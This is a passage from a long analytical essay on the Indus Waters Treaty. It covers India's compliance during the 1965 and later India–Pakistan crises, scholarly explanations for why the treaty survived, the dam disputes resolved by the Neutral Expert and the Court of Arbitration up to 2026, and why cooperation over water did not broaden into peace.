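India denied breaking the treaty. Singh (1966), in *Letter dated 20 January 1966 from the Acting Permanent Representative of India*, enclosed a reply that was largely about procedure. Pakistan had to place an order, called an indent, before India could send water into the Central Bari Doab Channels, and it had not placed one. Pakistan said the war had cut communications. India answered that Pakistan had sent it a different notice under the treaty in late September, through the World Bank. India said that at Ferozepur, heavy shelling of the headworks and shooting in the area after the ceasefire had made it very difficult and at times impossible to regulate the water.

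K. L. Rao, India's minister of irrigation and power, had been franker in parliament. He called it fortunate that Pakistan had sent no order, because the Indian districts of Amritsar and Gurdaspur had got the full benefit of the water. It usually went to about 600,000 acres of Pakistani land.

Neither letter gives flow measurements, so they do not show how much water Pakistan lost. But India never claimed to have supplied the Central Bari Doab Channels, and it admitted to trouble at Ferozepur, even though Rao had said in November that Pakistan was getting its full 25% of the Eastern rivers. It seems very likely that Pakistani farms went short of water. The Morning, a Sri Lankan newspaper, repeats the common claim that India did not violate the treaty in 1965 or in any later war. Whether the shortfall was a violation depends on who was to blame for it, and no expert or court ever ruled on that.

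The duties that failed were the ones with short deadlines. At Ferozepur the two countries accounted for the water in ten-day periods, so even a week of shelling could leave Pakistan short. India's other duties allowed more time. It owed one payment a year, and river data for September were not due until the end of December. The commissioners had already held their annual meeting, in Pakistan in May and June, when the war began. A seven-week war could pass without either side missing any of these deadlines.

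Even so, both governments continued to argue their case under the treaty. Neither said the war had ended or suspended it, and each cited numbered paragraphs of Annexure H against the other. In January 1966, after the two countries' leaders agreed at Tashkent to pull back their armies, India proposed that the Permanent Indus Commission take up Pakistan's complaint. It offered to hold the next meeting in Delhi whenever Pakistan liked and, as a gesture of goodwill, to let water through the canals in the territory its troops still held if Pakistan would order it.

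By late 1967 the commission was doing its ordinary work again. Lok Sabha's *Supply of River Water to West Pakistan* (1967) records that the commissioners met in Islamabad from 8 to 14 November, after the World Bank had certified that some of Pakistan's replacement works were ready. They agreed that India would cut Pakistan's share of the Beas at Ferozepur from 79% to 67% for the winter. One member of parliament complained that Pakistani engineers had been refusing to meet Indian ones. Rao denied it and said both sides were carrying out the treaty very well.

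In the same exchange, Rao cited Article XI when questioned about the Mangla dam. By his account, half the dam stands on land that India claims, and India's high commissioner had attended its opening. Nath Pai, an opposition member, asked whether the government wanted other neighbours to occupy Indian territory and build dams there too. Rao replied that under Article XI nothing done at Mangla affected India's sovereign rights.

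### Easier tests after 1970

By the next war, the treaty required much less of India. The payments ended in 1969 and the transition ended on 31 March 1970. The next day, Rao told parliament that India had diverted the last 4,700 cubic feet of water a second away from Pakistan and into canals in Rajasthan, Haryana and Punjab. The Tribune's *Flow of water from rivers to Pak stopped* says that the treaty itself had expired, an understandable mistake because the part most Indians had heard about was over.

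When the two countries fought again in December 1971, India owed Pakistan no money and no deliveries from the Eastern rivers. It had to leave the Western rivers alone, except for its permitted uses, and keep exchanging data, notices and visits. Its obligations were the same in 1999, when Pakistani troops crossed into the mountains near Kargil, and in 2001 and 2002, when the two armies faced each other across the border for about ten months.

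Most published accounts of the treaty in these years are general. Kebebew and colleagues write that it "stood firm" through the fighting of 1971 and 1999, but mention no meetings, inspections or records of flow. The World Bank says that it survived "frequent tensions, including conflict". *Water(y) politics and India-Pakistan relations* says more specifically that the commissioners have met at least once every year since the signing. That may well be right, but the 1971 war lasted two weeks and the Kargil fighting less than three months, so the commissioners could have met every year without meeting during a war.

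These accounts are probably right that India did not interfere with the Western rivers, since Pakistan would have had every reason to protest loudly, as it did in 1965. But general statements cannot establish whether the data arrived on time and the inspections took place.

The standoff of 2001 and 2002 was in one way a harder test of the treaty than the two wars before it, because India was looking for ways to punish Pakistan without fighting. After gunmen attacked the Indian parliament in December 2001, India recalled its high commissioner, stopped trains and buses across the border and closed its airspace to Pakistani aircraft. It did not suspend the treaty, though that was another obvious option.

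### Little left to share, and few dams to close

Pakistan had clear reasons to keep the treaty in all these crises. It lies downstream, and the treaty was the only binding promise it had that India would leave the Western rivers alone. India's reasons are less obvious, because it lies upstream, has the stronger army, and was giving up water and freedom to build.

Renewable Matter's *Water as weapon* gives a common explanation, that dividing the rivers worked as the World Bank had hoped and left the two countries with little to fight over. The events of 1965 support this. Trouble broke out at the places where Indian engineers still handled Pakistan's water, and Pakistan's protest did not mention the Western rivers. By 1971, Indian engineers no longer handled Pakistan's water anywhere.

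India also had built very little on the Western rivers that it could have used as a weapon. In 1965, according to Rao, it had developed only 0.4 million kilowatts of hydropower in the whole basin, almost all of it at Bhakra on the Sutlej. Salal, the first large Indian plant on the Chenab, did not start generating until 1987. *You Cannot Put a River in Abeyance* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) reports that Naho Mirumachi, who studies shared rivers at King's College London, thinks stopping the flow would be slow and enormously expensive even today.

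But the lack of dams explains only what happened on the Western rivers. At Ferozepur India controlled the gates, as Rao reminded parliament in 1967: "the water is in our hands, we can stop it." After the war India still went back to delivering most of the Beas to Pakistan, and it waited for the commissioners to agree before reducing the amount. If it had been keeping the treaty only where it had no choice, it would have kept that water.

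Both explanations also hold only for a limited time. India gives up nothing by leaving a river alone until it wants to build there, and once it has built, it can hold the water back.

### Alam's argument about water

Undala Alam, whose thesis is the source of much of what is known about the negotiations, has a more general explanation. India and Pakistan signed the treaty even though they met all the conditions under which many writers in the 1990s expected countries to go to war over water. *Questioning the water wars rationale* (Alam, 2002) sets out these conditions: water is scarce, the countries compete to use it, and they are already enemies for other reasons.

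Alam calls the reason "water rationality". A country needs a secure long-term supply of fresh water, and nothing else can replace it. War seldom secures one, because the winner still has to share the river with its neighbour. So governments tend to cooperate over water even with countries they hate, whatever their politicians say in public. Alam claims only that cooperation is the more likely outcome, and that it doesn't have to wait for peace.

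She points to the Jordan basin, where Israeli and Jordanian officials met two or three times a year from the mid-1950s to discuss the water, decades before their governments made peace. She also cites the geographer Aaron Wolf, who found only seven minor armed clashes over water in modern times and no full water war for about 4,500 years. By comparison, there were 145 treaties since 1870 on uses of shared rivers other than navigation.

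An Oxford dissertation, *The Great Indus Puzzle*, argues that this explanation does not work for India. An upstream country with the stronger army can secure its water without cooperation, and the dissertation says Alam never explains why India needed Pakistan's. It is mainly about why India agreed to negotiate in 1951, but the objection applies equally to why India kept the treaty later.

India kept to the treaty in 1965, Rao told the Lok Sabha, because it was getting the Eastern rivers through it. India had irrigated 4 million acres in the basin at partition and now irrigated 7.8 million. It planned to reach 12 million with the Pong dam on the Beas and new canals into Rajasthan. Pakistan had given up its claim to the Eastern rivers only in return for the treaty. If India broke it, Rao said, Pakistan would gladly return to its 1947 position and claim them again. It was a bad time for India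 to reopen the question, because it had made more than half of its payments and was four and a half years away from having the rivers to itself.

A shortage of rain made the choice harder. The Sutlej was carrying about 70% of the previous year's water and the Beas 65%. In the Rajya Sabha's *Stoppage of Water Supply to Pakistan under Indus Waters Treaty* (1965), the upper house of parliament heard that the chief minister of Punjab wanted to stop the releases to Pakistan because of the shortage. The national government refused, partly because keeping the treaty would give India full use of the Eastern rivers sooner. It gave up some water in a dry year to protect a much larger supply later, as Alam's theory predicts.

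After 1970, though, the theory fits India much less well. By then India held the Eastern rivers in law and in practice, and breaking the treaty would not have put them in much danger, so India, unlike Pakistan, mostly did not have to worry about its water. The dissertation's objection is therefore a good one for 1971, 1999 and 2002.

Alam's argument is also hard to test. She uses a second term, "water irrationality", for governments that endanger their long-term supply for a short-term gain. The term reasonably describes what some governments do, but if cooperation counts as water rationality and refusal to cooperate counts as water irrationality, neither can prove the theory wrong. To be testable, the theory would have to predict which governments will take the longer view. Her thesis is mostly about how the two countries reached agreement and does not apply the theory to their conduct in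 wartime.

### Outside money

Rao's other main argument to parliament was that India was not giving Pakistan any money. India paid its instalments into the World Bank's fund, and the Bank paid the contractors. Rao said that about 80% of the contractors were foreign. Some members believed that Pakistan had spent the money on fortifying the Ichhogil Canal, near Lahore. Rao answered that Pakistan had built the canal with its own funds. It had started digging in 1948, in case India cut off its water again. He had seen the concrete gun posts along the canal and thought they had cost a million rupees at most in total.

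Withholding the money would not have hurt Pakistan much either. Rao put India's share at about 80 million rupees a year, while the Bank was giving Pakistan 600 to 700 million. The works would have gone on without India's money, and India would have become a defaulter. Rao did not want India to default, because the Bank also lent to India and had helped assemble a group of governments that gave India aid. Alam lists $56 million in American and World Bank loans for India's own works under the settlement, mainly the dam on the Beas.

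This explanation has the best evidence for 1965, because the minister responsible gave it at the time. Some caution is needed, since a minister facing an angry parliament would find it easier to say that India was honouring an obligation to the World Bank than a promise to Pakistan. But the argument was plausible, and the government used it in both houses, telling the upper house that the treaty was "in effect" a pact between three parties.

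Money is a much weaker explanation for the treaty's survival in the later crises. India had finished paying by 1971, and by 1999 the World Bank had little to do under the treaty except appoint people when asked.

### Engineers, and a treaty without an exit

Other scholars credit the way the treaty's institutions work. *The Great Indus Puzzle* attributes this view to Neda Zawahri and to Reeta Tremblay and Julian Schofield, and accepts it as an explanation of why India kept the treaty after 1960. They argue that when states set up a body to deal with a shared problem and its routines become established, continuing to cooperate is easier than stopping. The Permanent Indus Commission seems a good example. Its members were engineers who worked to a fixed calendar, and few people outside the two governments paid attention to what they did.

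In 1965, however, the commission played almost no part during the crisis. It had not met since June when India proposed a meeting the following January. The arguments took place publicly, in parliament and in letters to the UN. Nath Pai objected to the irrigation minister opening the debate because he considered the matter a political question about India's whole relationship with Pakistan. Ministers, not engineers, decided whether India would pay, and they could have decided otherwise.

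The commission was more useful after the fighting stopped. In 1967 the two commissioners agreed on a new percentage of the Beas within a week, which ministers would have found very hard two years after a war. But the commission could bring the two sides back to the treaty only once their governments wanted to return. According to King's Global Affairs, Mirumachi makes a similar point about treaties in general, saying that they channel the politics of a river only for as long as both sides accept them.

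Another possible reason is the treaty's text, which doesn't let either government withdraw on its own. A government that wanted to leave would have to violate the treaty openly, and might then have to defend itself before a Neutral Expert or a court. Rao warned that Pakistan could use those procedures to cause "complete confusion", and he thought that keeping the treaty made India look stable and mature.

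The treaty's lack of an exit clause made leaving harder, but how much harder depended on how much the government in Delhi cared about its reputation. India did not suspend its obligations when Limaye asked it to in 1965, but it did in 2025. The text was the same both times, so the text alone cannot explain the difference.

### How much the wars prove

If the lack of an exit clause or the commission's routines had been enough to preserve the treaty, it should have lasted whatever else changed, because both were there every year. The broad form of Alam's argument also implies that the treaty should have lasted, since both countries always need water. The other explanations depend on circumstances that changed. Dividing the rivers kept the peace as long as India built little on the Western rivers, and India could not use those rivers as a weapon until it had built more. India's wish to secure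 the Eastern rivers mattered until 1970, and its concern about foreign lenders mattered most while the fund was paying for the works.

In 1965 all of these circumstances favoured the treaty. By 2002 India had its rivers, the fund had long been closed, and India was building large plants on the Chenab. The treaty still held, probably because India gave up little by keeping it and still could not have hurt Pakistan quickly by breaking it. Fear may also have helped, since both countries had tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and a threat to Pakistan's water would have made a crisis more dangerous.

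In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. On this view, India's compliance on the Western rivers in 1971 is weak evidence that the treaty restrained it, because India had few works there and would have let the water flow even without a treaty.

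Many Indian writers take the opposite view. ICPS's *Water, Terror, and Transborder Realities* says the treaty lasted because India honoured it in good faith and with extraordinary generosity, despite three wars that Pakistan had imposed on India. India did leave Pakistan about 80% of the water, but it made that concession in 1960. Leaving the water alone afterwards was a much smaller concession, because India could have done little with it.

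## How well did outside experts and arbitrators settle the disputes over dams?

India has notified Pakistan of at least 86 hydropower projects on the Western rivers since 1960, according to the Court of Arbitration's *Award on Issues of General Interpretation of the Indus Waters Treaty* (2025). Of these, 32 are run-of-river plants under the full design rules, 53 are very small plants and one is a storage dam. Only three, Baglihar, Kishenganga and Ratle, have gone to an outside expert or a court. The award also traces older disputes through the minutes of the Permanent Indus Commission. The commissioners settled several of those disputes themselves but could not settle Salal or Tulbul. The two governments took over both, with very different results.

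### Salal and Tulbul

Salal is a 690-megawatt plant on the Chenab. From 1974 the commissioners argued about its low outlets, spillway gates and turbine intakes, which Pakistan suspected broke three of the design rules in paragraph 8 of Annexure D. They met twice within five weeks in the spring of 1976 to discuss Pakistan's questions but did not agree. The two governments then negotiated directly and signed a separate Salal agreement on 14 April 1978.

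India made most of the concessions. It built the plant with no working storage, lowered the spillway gates and plugged the low outlets with concrete. Without those outlets, India could not flush the reservoir, and silt soon filled much of it. This probably explains why Indian engineers fought so hard for low gates at every large dam that followed.

Tulbul is a barrage that India began to build in the 1980s where the Jhelum leaves Wular Lake. India said the barrage would hold back water to keep the river deep enough for boats in winter, and the treaty allows navigation. Pakistan said a gated barrage at the mouth of a lake is a storage dam, and the treaty bars India from storing water on the main stem of the Jhelum except to control floods. The legal question is hard because both descriptions are accurate.

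India stopped work in 1987. The commissioners treated the matter as a "question" under Article IX and visited the site several times, most recently in 2013, but neither country took it to an expert or a court. With work stopped, Pakistan had little reason to risk a ruling. India could have forced a decision by resuming work, but according to Pakistan's commissioner it has not done so.

### Baglihar: an engineer's answer

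India notified Pakistan of the Baglihar plant, also on the Chenab, in May 1992, and Pakistan objected that August. The commissioners discussed it on and off for more than twelve years. In January 2005 Pakistan asked the World Bank for a Neutral Expert, the first time either country had used the procedure. The Bank appointed Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss engineer, who gave his decision on 12 February 2007.

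Pakistan argued that India had overestimated the largest flood the dam would have to pass, did not need gates on its spillway, had set its turbine intake too low and had made the pool too big. Lafitte decided as follows, with heights in metres above sea level:

| Point in dispute | India's design | Lafitte's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Largest flood to plan for | 16,500 m³/s | 16,500 m³/s |
| Gates on the spillway | Yes | Yes |
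| Sill of the main spillway | 821 m | 821 m |
| Low outlets | 808 m | 808 m allowed, about 800 m preferred |
| Top of the dam | 844.5 m | 843.0 m |
| Turbine intake | 818 m | 821 m |
| Pondage | 37.5 million m³ | 32.56 million m³ |

Each government could claim a partial win. Pakistan got a lower dam, a higher intake and a pool 13% smaller than India had planned. But the pool was still more than five times the 6.22 million cubic metres Pakistan had calculated, and India won on the gates and outlets, which mattered most for controlling the river. Lafitte even advised India to put the low outlets eight metres deeper than in its design, to protect a nearby town from floods.

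Lafitte's reasoning mattered more for later dams than his figures did. He held that engineers should read the treaty in light of new technical standards. He surveyed 13,000 spillways worldwide and found that 89% of those built for floods as large as Baglihar's had gates, so he concluded that Baglihar needed them too. He also said that India should clear out silt every monsoon by lowering the reservoir to about 17 metres below the top of the dead storage. The treaty forbids using dead storage for operation, but Lafitte classed clearing silt as maintenance.

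Pakistan disliked this reasoning but accepted the decision, and India changed the design. When India first filled the reservoir in August 2008, Pakistan complained that the Chenab had fallen below the treaty's minimum for such fillings. The commissioners closed that complaint themselves in 2010. In the years after Lafitte's decision, they also settled Pakistan's questions about three other plants, Nimoo Bazgo, Chutak and Uri-II. The procedure then worked much as its drafters must have hoped, with an outsider deciding one hard case and the commissioners going back to handling the rest.

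### Kishenganga: nine cubic metres a second

The next case involved a river called the Kishenganga in India and the Neelum in Pakistan. It flows from the Indian side of Kashmir to the Pakistani side and joins the Jhelum at Muzaffarabad. India wanted to divert water from it near Gurez, through a 330-megawatt hydroelectric plant, into a different tributary of the Jhelum. The water would still reach Pakistan through the Jhelum, but less would flow through the Neelum valley and to the Neelum-Jhelum hydroelectric plant that Pakistan was planning there.

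Pakistan's commissioner first heard of India's Kishanganga project in 1988. India initially planned a storage dam holding 220 million cubic metres, but in 2006 it switched to a run-of-river plant holding 18.35 million. Pakistan still had six questions, and in May 2010 it took two of them to the first Court of Arbitration formed under the treaty. It asked whether India could divert the river, and whether India could drain the reservoir below the dead storage level to flush out silt.

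India thought the court had no authority over the case, but it appointed two of the seven arbitrators and argued its side. In September 2011 the court let India continue most of the works during the case. It barred only permanent structures on the riverbed that might make it impossible to restore the river's full flow, and told the two countries to inspect the site together.

In February 2013 the court allowed the diversion on condition that India keep a minimum flow in the Neelum below the dam. On 20 December 2013 it set that minimum at 9 cubic metres a second, or the river's whole flow when less than that reaches the dam. Either country could ask for a new figure seven years after the diversion began.

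Pakistan won the second question, which had much wider effects. The court ruled that India may not draw a run-of-river reservoir below its dead storage level except in an unforeseen emergency, and that a build-up of silt does not count as one. India asked whether a future plant could be an exception if no other way of clearing silt would work at that site. The court replied that the ban was general, but it exempted plants already running, including Baglihar, and plants under construction whose designs Pakistan had not opposed. The ruling barred India from drawing down the reservoir in this case, although an expert had told it six years earlier to draw down another one every year.

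India opened the Kishenganga plant in 2018. Nobody outside India can say whether it releases the 9 cubic metres a second. Pakistan's commissioner, Syed Muhammad Mehar Ali Shah, testified that he and his predecessor had been asking since 2014 to inspect the arrangements for releasing the water, and that India had never arranged a visit. India was not in court to answer him, so his is the only account. If he is right, India has broken its duty to allow prompt inspections, even if it is releasing the water.

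### Two requests about the same two dams

Pakistan's other questions, about Kishenganga's design, were still open. By then Pakistan had nearly the same questions about Ratle, an 850-megawatt plant on the Chenab that India had notified it of in August 2012. Ratle's planned pool was 23.86 million cubic metres, three times the size of Kishenganga's, and its spillway had five large gated openings, with the bottom of the gates about 31 metres below the dead storage level.

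The commissioners discussed the two plants at four meetings between March 2013 and February 2015. The Court of Arbitration's *Award on the Competence of the Court* (2023) quotes the minutes, which show that Lafitte's decision made a new agreement harder to reach. India's commissioner defended his pondage figures by saying that an eminent expert had used the same approach at Baglihar. Pakistan's commissioner answered that Lafitte had replaced the treaty's definition of firm power with one from the American Society of Civil Engineers, and that Pakistan needed a general ruling for all future projects.

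In little more than a year, Pakistan and India swapped positions on whether a Neutral Expert should decide their dispute. Pakistan asked for an expert first, in July 2015, but India called the request premature and wanted more talks. In February 2016 Pakistan withdrew the request, saying that the disagreement now raised legal questions that would come up again at every dam, and began the steps towards a court. On 11 August 2016 India gave notice that it intended to ask for a Neutral Expert. Pakistan asked for a court on 19 August, and India sent the World Bank its request for an expert on 4 October.

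India and Pakistan had good reasons to want different bodies to hear the dispute. The only expert to rule until then had mostly sided with India, while the only court had banned flushing at every future run-of-river plant, as Pakistan wanted.

The World Bank told both governments that the situation was "unprecedented" and that it was deeply worried about two parallel cases. It offered a mediator. In November it began to act on both requests anyway, drawing lots for the officials who would choose the court's umpires and proposing names for the expert. On 12 December 2016, its president paused both processes "in the interest of preserving the Treaty" and hoped that the two countries would agree by the end of January.

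The pause lasted until 31 March 2022, when the Bank let both cases go ahead. Pakistan, which had the most to lose from delay, protested repeatedly. It had asked the court to stop India from building the disputed parts of both dams while the case ran, but there was no court to give such an order until the Bank acted. Kishenganga went into service during the pause. By the end of 2022, Michel Lino, a French engineer, was in place as Neutral Expert, alongside a five-member court.

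### India's objections and the court's reply

India has never appeared before this court. India explained why in a letter and a note to the World Bank on 21 December 2022. The arbitrators treated these papers as India's pleading, grouped the arguments in them into six objections, and unanimously rejected all six on 6 July 2023.

India's main argument was that Article IX sets out steps that the two countries must follow in order. The commission tries to settle the disagreement first, then the Neutral Expert. On India's reading, a disagreement becomes a "dispute" that can go to a court only if both commissioners agree that it is one or the expert decides that it is. India pointed out that the treaty lets "either Commissioner" ask for an expert but does not use those words about a court. Since dam design is on the list of matters for an expert, India argued, Pakistan could not go straight to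 arbitrators.

The Court of Arbitration answered from the wording of the same article. A disagreement must go to an expert if one commissioner thinks it is on the list and one commissioner has asked for an expert. If nobody has asked, the disagreement can go to a court. Otherwise, a government could block both routes by insisting that a matter belonged to an expert and then declining to request one. The Kishenganga court had given this answer to the same Indian argument in 2013, and the new court held that India was bound by it.

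India also argued that Article IX barred Pakistan from applying to a court because an expert was already dealing with the matter. It cited Pakistan's request for an expert in July 2015 and its own notice of 11 August 2016. The court replied that Pakistan had withdrawn its request, as India had acknowledged in writing, and that India's notice only announced an intention to make one. India made its actual request after Pakistan had started the arbitration. The court read the bar as applying only to the steps that lead up to asking for a court, so appointing an expert later could not undo the case.

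The dates favor Pakistan less than this suggests. Under the treaty, about two weeks should pass between a notice of intention and a formal request for an expert, and Pakistan started the arbitration eight days into that period. Still, India had known since February that Pakistan wanted a court. India could have asked for an expert at any time in those six months, and it had spent the previous year resisting one.

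India also raised three narrower objections: that Pakistan had not met the treaty's conditions on negotiation, that the court's members had not been properly appointed, and that a court was not "necessary". The arbitrators found that Pakistan had followed the required steps, that the appointments complied with Annexure G, and that the treaty contains no separate test of necessity.

India stayed away altogether because of its remaining objection, that an illegally formed court cannot rule on its own legality. India said that, as a sovereign state, it could interpret the treaty for itself and decline to recognise such a body, and that its position was not open to discussion "in any forum".

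The court answered that India had exercised its sovereignty by ratifying the treaty. Annexure G provides that the court "shall decide all questions relating to its competence", and arbitrators between states have had this power since at least the Alabama Claims case between the United States and Britain, which ended in 1872. If either government could decide whether a court was lawful, it could stop any case it disliked, and the treaty could not guarantee a binding settlement. The arbitrators also noted that in the Kishenganga case India had raised similar objections, left the court to decide them, and dropped its preliminary challenge to its jurisdiction in July 2011.

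The treaty's text supports the court's position much more strongly than India's. India's claim to be the only judge of its own obligations is especially weak, because Pakistan could make the same claim about any ruling that favoured India. But India was right to worry that two bodies might give contradictory answers about the same dams. This had already happened with the flushing of silt. India also noted that the treaty expressly makes an expert's decision binding on a court but does not say that a court's decision binds an expert.

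### Reading the treaty strictly

The court continued without India. It ordered Pakistan to hand over documents from its files, and reconstructed India's views from the commission's minutes and the two earlier cases. In April 2025 India declared the treaty in abeyance, and the arbitrators held that this did not affect their authority.

The arbitrators gave their main ruling on how to interpret the treaty on 8 August 2025. They held that India must let the Western rivers flow and that hydropower is an exception to be read strictly. They therefore concluded, contrary to Lafitte, that India may not simply build the plant that modern engineering would consider best for the site, because the treaty's design rules deliberately depart from normal practice. India could not justify a gated spillway on the Chenab just because such spillways are common elsewhere.

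The court set out steps for deciding on low outlets. India must first try to design the plant without any. It may include one only if no other method of dealing with silt, or with whatever else the outlet is for, would work as well or nearly as well. It must then identify which sizes and positions would work under generally accepted engineering practice, and choose the smallest and highest. Gated spillways must pass a similar test, and turbine intakes should normally sit just below the dead storage level. The dam may rise above the full pool only as far as safety requires, and India may not design it so that somebody could easily raise the water level later.

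The court held that India may not consider cost when working out how small an outlet or spillway can be or how high it can be placed. This is open to challenge, because Paragraph 8 refers to "sound and economical design", which many engineers would take to mean that cost matters.

The arbitrators agreed on everything except pondage, on which they split four to one. The majority held that India must calculate pondage from a realistic forecast of the plant's capacity and of the demand it will serve, and must respect the treaty's daily and weekly rules on releasing water. The ruling did not settle how to judge whether a forecast is realistic. Pakistan asked for a clarification in September 2025, and the court answered several of its points on 8 November. The Court of Arbitration's *Supplemental Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026) records that the court declined to say how India must forecast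 capacity and demand, because it had not yet decided that question. The court offered to hold another round of hearings, and Pakistan asked for one five days later.

Those hearings took place in The Hague on 2 and 3 February 2026. India did not reply to its invitation, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing for the Second Phase* (2026). Even so, in March the court added to its record logbooks that India had given the Neutral Expert, which showed how India used the pools at Baglihar and Kishenganga.

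The second award, of 15 May 2026, was unanimous. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026), India's forecasts of capacity and demand must be "realistic, well-founded, and defensible", meaning that they must match how the plant will actually run and India must not use them to inflate the pool. The court will presume that a forecast complies if the plant generates at times of peak demand and spreads its output over the week in line with real demand. India may assume a different pattern if it produces data to justify it.

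This targets schedules like India's midweek one for Kiru. If demand on the northern grid is fairly even from day to day, as seems likely for such a large system, Kiru's pool is probably too big.

The court also ruled that pondage calculations must exclude any water that India has to keep flowing downstream, either because it is diverting a tributary of the Jhelum or to prevent serious environmental harm on Pakistan's side. If the hypothetical on-and-off plant always had to release 10 of its river's 100 cubic metres a second, the legal limit on its pool would fall from 8.64 million cubic metres to about 7.78 million. India can avoid the reduction by regulating the flow some other way below the plant.

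### The case still before the Neutral Expert

None of these awards decides whether Kishenganga or Ratle complies with the treaty. The court chose to settle the general rules first, and Lino is also considering the details of both plants. India took part in his proceedings from the start but refused any coordination between him and the court. The court's chairman had proposed coordinating in February 2023, and Lino declined that May.

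On 7 January 2025 Lino ruled that all the points India had referred to him were on the treaty's list and that he would decide them. He said the court's questions were at a "higher level" than his own, and that the answers would not fully settle whether the two designs comply. The court would interpret the rules and Lino would apply them to the two dams, which was close to the division of labour that Pakistan had wanted and India had opposed.

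Since putting the treaty in abeyance, India has also stopped attending Lino's hearings. He has continued without it, and his decision is expected around July 2027, almost fifteen years after India notified Pakistan of Ratle. By then he will have to decide whether to accept the court's finding that its awards control what later experts may decide. If he accepts it, the expert India asked for will judge India's dams by the strict reading Pakistan obtained from the court. If he does not, the two countries will have two binding but incompatible answers, as India warned.

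### Did the rulings help the engineers or replace them?

Outside experts and arbitrators settled the disputes fairly well up to 2013. India changed its design for Baglihar, Pakistan accepted a decision it thought wrong, and the commissioners then reached agreement on three more plants. Neither government withdrew from the Kishenganga case. Outside decisions seem to have helped the engineers' work in those years by resolving the few questions on which neither commissioner could give in.

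The commission has done much less since. Shah, a witness for one side, testified that from 2018 it met only once a year, for at most two days including the time to write up and sign the minutes, and that it carried out no inspections after 2019. He also said that India sent incomplete data and revealed its designs when construction was already well under way. Meeting once a year does not by itself show that the commission was collapsing, since it met that rarely in many years of the 1970s and 1990s. The lack of inspections is more serious, because the commissioners had been touring the rivers since 1961.

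The engineers would probably have struggled even if nobody had ever asked for a court, judging by what happened during the World Bank's pause. The Bank stopped the cases over Kishenganga and Ratle so that the two governments could talk. For more than five years no expert or court heard either dispute, and the governments still settled nothing. Relations were also getting worse for reasons unrelated to water, including attacks on Indian soldiers in Kashmir in 2016 and 2019.

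Litigation made compromise harder in one way. At Salal, India could give up its low outlets in an agreement that covered only that dam. By 2013, both commissioners knew that an expert or a court might use any concession they made at Ratle against them at the next plant, and India had dozens more to build. The American lawyer John Laylin had described the same fear among the engineers of the 1950s. The court's 2025 ruling that its interpretations bind later cases has made the outcome of each case matter even more.

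## Why did cooperation over water not lead to a wider peace?

David Lilienthal hoped that working together on the rivers would eventually help India and Pakistan settle Kashmir. Under the treaty, engineers from the two countries kept exchanging data and meeting for more than sixty years. If functionalism is right, some of that cooperation should have spread beyond water.

Cooperation over the rivers could have led India and Pakistan to do more joint work on water, such as building a shared dam or agreeing rules for groundwater. It could also have spread to other fields, such as trade, or helped them move towards a settlement of Kashmir.

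### What grew and what did not

Cooperation on the rivers themselves hardly grew. Article VII allows the two countries to build engineering works together, but they have never built any. They went beyond the treaty only in small ways, such as the extra flood data, which India could stop providing at any time, and the Salal agreement, which only settled a dispute over one dam.

The basin has also developed problems that the treaty does not cover. Chatham House's *India and Pakistan still cannot agree to restore the Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) reports that perennial snow and ice cover there shrank by up to 24.8% between 2001 and 2021. The treaty has no mechanism for adjusting to this. It also largely omits groundwater, although farmers pump so much of it that NASA ranks the basin's aquifer as the second most overstressed in the world. Neither country can manage these problems well alone, because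 the aquifer runs under the border in Punjab and meltwater from Indian-held mountains feeds Pakistani canals.

India and Pakistan reached no agreement on the new problems they shared, although they had a standing commission of engineers who could have studied them. Functionalism most clearly predicts that cooperation will grow under these conditions. One likely reason it did not is that any rule for dividing a shrinking supply would require deciding who loses water, which the engineers of the 1950s had never managed to settle.

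India and Pakistan sometimes cooperated in other fields, but little of this seems to have resulted from their cooperation over water. Trade nearly stopped with the 1965 war and did not resume for nine years. India gave Pakistan normal trading terms in 1996 and withdrew them in February 2019, and Pakistan suspended trade that August. In 1985 both countries joined the new South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation, but its charter excludes "bilateral and contentious issues" from discussion.

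In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and in 1992 they began exchanging lists of them every January. The arrangement closely resembles the water treaty because officials hand over specified information on fixed dates, whatever else is happening. But it grew out of fears in the 1980s that India might bomb Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant, and there is no obvious sign that its drafters took the idea from the Permanent Indus Commission.

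Ayub Khan raised Kashmir with Nehru during the visit on which they signed the treaty, but made no progress. Ministers then held six rounds of talks on Kashmir between December 1962 and May 1963. India had just lost a border war with China, and the United States and Britain were pressing it to settle with Pakistan. That pressure was a more immediate cause of the talks than the treaty, although the timing also fits Lilienthal's theory. The talks failed, and two years later India and Pakistan were at war.

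India and Pakistan probably came closest to a settlement between 2004 and 2007, when envoys of Manmohan Singh, India's prime minister, and Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president, secretly discussed self-government for both parts of Kashmir and easier travel between them. Cooperation over water was not going especially well at the time, since the Baglihar dispute was before a Neutral Expert. The Tulbul barrage was also one of eight subjects in the public talks that ran alongside the secret ones. Water was therefore another dispute for the peace talks to settle, whereas Lilienthal had expected success on water to make talks on other issues possible.

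### Separate rivers, separate interests

One explanation is that the treaty gave the two countries too little to do together. Ramaswamy Iyer, formerly the top civil servant in India's water ministry, saw the treaty as a continuation of partition. When six European governments pooled their coal and steel, companies, unions and officials in all six had to deal with one another, and some came to want more cooperation. After 1970, Indian farmers on the Sutlej and Pakistani farmers on the Chenab had no such dealings. They got water from their own country's canals, and the only people whose jobs depended on cooperation were the two commissioners and their small staffs.

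Mali, Mauritania and Senegal jointly manage dams on the Senegal River and share the benefits, which Chatham House says has helped to reduce conflict. This is a good example of the joint development that Lilienthal had in mind, but shared dams do not guarantee peace either. Mauritania and Senegal fought along the river in 1989, soon after the three countries had completed two large dams together.

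The division of the rivers explains fairly well why India and Pakistan cooperated so little on the rivers beyond the treaty. It explains less well why they did not settle their dispute over Kashmir, because a joint dam seems unlikely to have changed either government's mind about territory. A treaty with more shared tasks might have led to wider cooperation, but both countries had already turned down joint development and would probably not have signed it.

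### The cost of insulation

Another explanation is the treaty's insulation from politics. Chatham House argues that governments too often leave water to engineers and exclude it from political negotiations, which limits what it can do for peace. The Indus Waters Treaty went far in separating water from politics. According to DailyO, an Indian opinion site, the text never mentions Jammu and Kashmir or the part that Pakistan administers by name, although it refers repeatedly to works and places there.

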